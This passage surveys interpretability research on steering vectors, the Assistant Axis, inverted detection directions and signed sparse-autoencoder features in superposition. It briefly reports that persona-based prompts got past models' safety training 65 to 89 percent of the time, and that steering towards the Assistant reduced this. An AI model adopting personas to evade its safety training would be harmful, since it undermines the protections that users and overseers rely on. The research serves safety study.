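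*Steering at the Source* (2026) steered two models, including Qwen2.5-7B, with six personas. Coherence declined earlier and more steeply when it amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. The paper describes suppression as a move towards neutral answers and amplification as a move towards behaviour outside the model's usual range. If this is right, text stays coherent for longer in whichever direction keeps the activations more familiar to the model, whether the sign is positive or negative.

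In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction with the model's default helpful character, the Assistant, at one end and a wide mix of roles at the other. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The axis is the model's average activation as the Assistant minus its average activation over the roles it fully played. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round the safety training. Without steering, those prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time.

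Steering away from the Assistant gave different results in each model. Qwen's responses usually described a human speaker, with an invented birthplace or years of experience. Gemma's more often described a nonhuman one, and Llama's were split evenly between the two. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. Since the far end of the axis is an average of many characters, no single character is the opposite of the Assistant. The axis puts angels and demons at a similar distance from the Assistant, so the difference that leads most people to call them opposites must lie along other directions.

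### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

Even a direction that has opposite effects when added and subtracted can have the wrong sign. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they subtracted the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Some of the resulting vectors separated the two kinds of text very well, but adding them made the model express the concept less, and subtracting them made it express the concept more. They found these inverted vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for concepts including corrigibility (accepting correction) and myopia (preferring short-term rewards).

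A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose one head has the value 1 on texts with the concept and −1 on texts without it, and so does the rest of the network. The output's score for the concept is

$$s = 5\times\text{rest} - 2\times\text{head}$$

Texts with the concept score 3 and texts without it score −3, so the head detects the concept perfectly. But raising the head's value by 1 lowers the score by 2. In this example, the head suppresses a concept that the rest of the network promotes. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause in real models, but they did find that an inverted vector shifts the activations of later heads as if the concept were absent.

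That shift let them decide which vectors to flip without generating any text. Flipping those vectors improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138 percent. Earlier studies had found individual prompts on which steering backfired, but inverted vectors have the reversed effect on average. For the opposite test, the data at both ends of a direction therefore determine which concept each end detects, but only an intervention can show which concept each end produces.

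### Features with only one side

Sparse autoencoders don't ask researchers to choose two sets of texts. They approximate an activation as a sum of learned directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero. In the usual design, no $z_i$ can be negative. The autoencoder therefore never uses $-d_i$ for feature $i$, and nothing in its loss gives the reversed feature a meaning. A researcher who subtracts the direction from an activation where the feature is active may only be removing the concept. Subtracting it where the feature is at zero leads into an unconstrained region.

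*AbsTopK* (2025) argues that this design breaks up two-sided concepts. For example, an axis from negative to positive sentiment becomes two features, or one end isn't represented. AbsTopK keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so one feature can represent both ends.

Independent results for this method are mixed. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signed features reduced reconstruction error by 30 to 40 percent on some synthetic data. On activations from a language model and a vision model, their error was higher than the standard TopK method's, contrary to the earlier work. Signed features were, however, more consistent across training runs. If most concepts in real models were two-sided, signed features should also have reconstructed the activations better, but the paper suggests that differences in training may explain the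 conflict with earlier results.

### When unrelated features share a line

A signed feature can also combine two unrelated concepts. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, trained small ReLU networks to compress many features into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. The features formed regular shapes, the simplest of which was two features at opposite ends of a line.

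Take two features with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, never negative, and a single number in which to store them. The network can use $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reconstruct them as

$$\hat x_1 = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat x_2 = \text{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.6, then $h$ is −0.6 and the reconstruction is (0, 0.6). Both are exact because the ReLU sets the inactive feature's negative value to zero. The reconstruction is wrong only when both features are active. At strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, $h$ is 0.2 and the network reconstructs (0.2, 0). If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is active on 9.5 percent of inputs and both are active on 0.25 percent.

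This arrangement helps the network because the features rarely occur together, whatever they mean. Hot and cold could share a line because they seldom describe the same thing, but so could sonnets and carburettors. Features arranged in larger shapes have no exact opposites. In a triangle of features, as in a triangle of class vectors, reversing one direction partly activates the other two.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured pairs of opposite features in a toy model, where two features had a cosine of −0.9998. A sparse autoencoder trained on the model's activations learned a single direction for both. This direction was active on every sample with the first feature and on none with the second, so removing it had no effect on the second feature. But the direction matched both features almost perfectly apart from the sign, so a researcher who compared only the angles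 would have counted the second feature as found.

It is unclear how often this happens in language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the arrangement of features depends on the training objective and on how the features are correlated. Correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead. The paper also notes that some quantities in language models vary along curves. A straight step backwards from a point on such a curve can land off the curve.

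Training several models from different random weights would help to separate the two explanations. If features are interchangeable apart from their meanings, the loss is the same whichever features share a line, and the pairing depends on the initialization. The reverse of "sonnet" might then be "carburettor" in one model and "glacier" in another. If the reverse of "hot" were "cold" in nearly all of the models, chance pairing would be an unlikely explanation, and something in their shared training text must have made the two words opposites.
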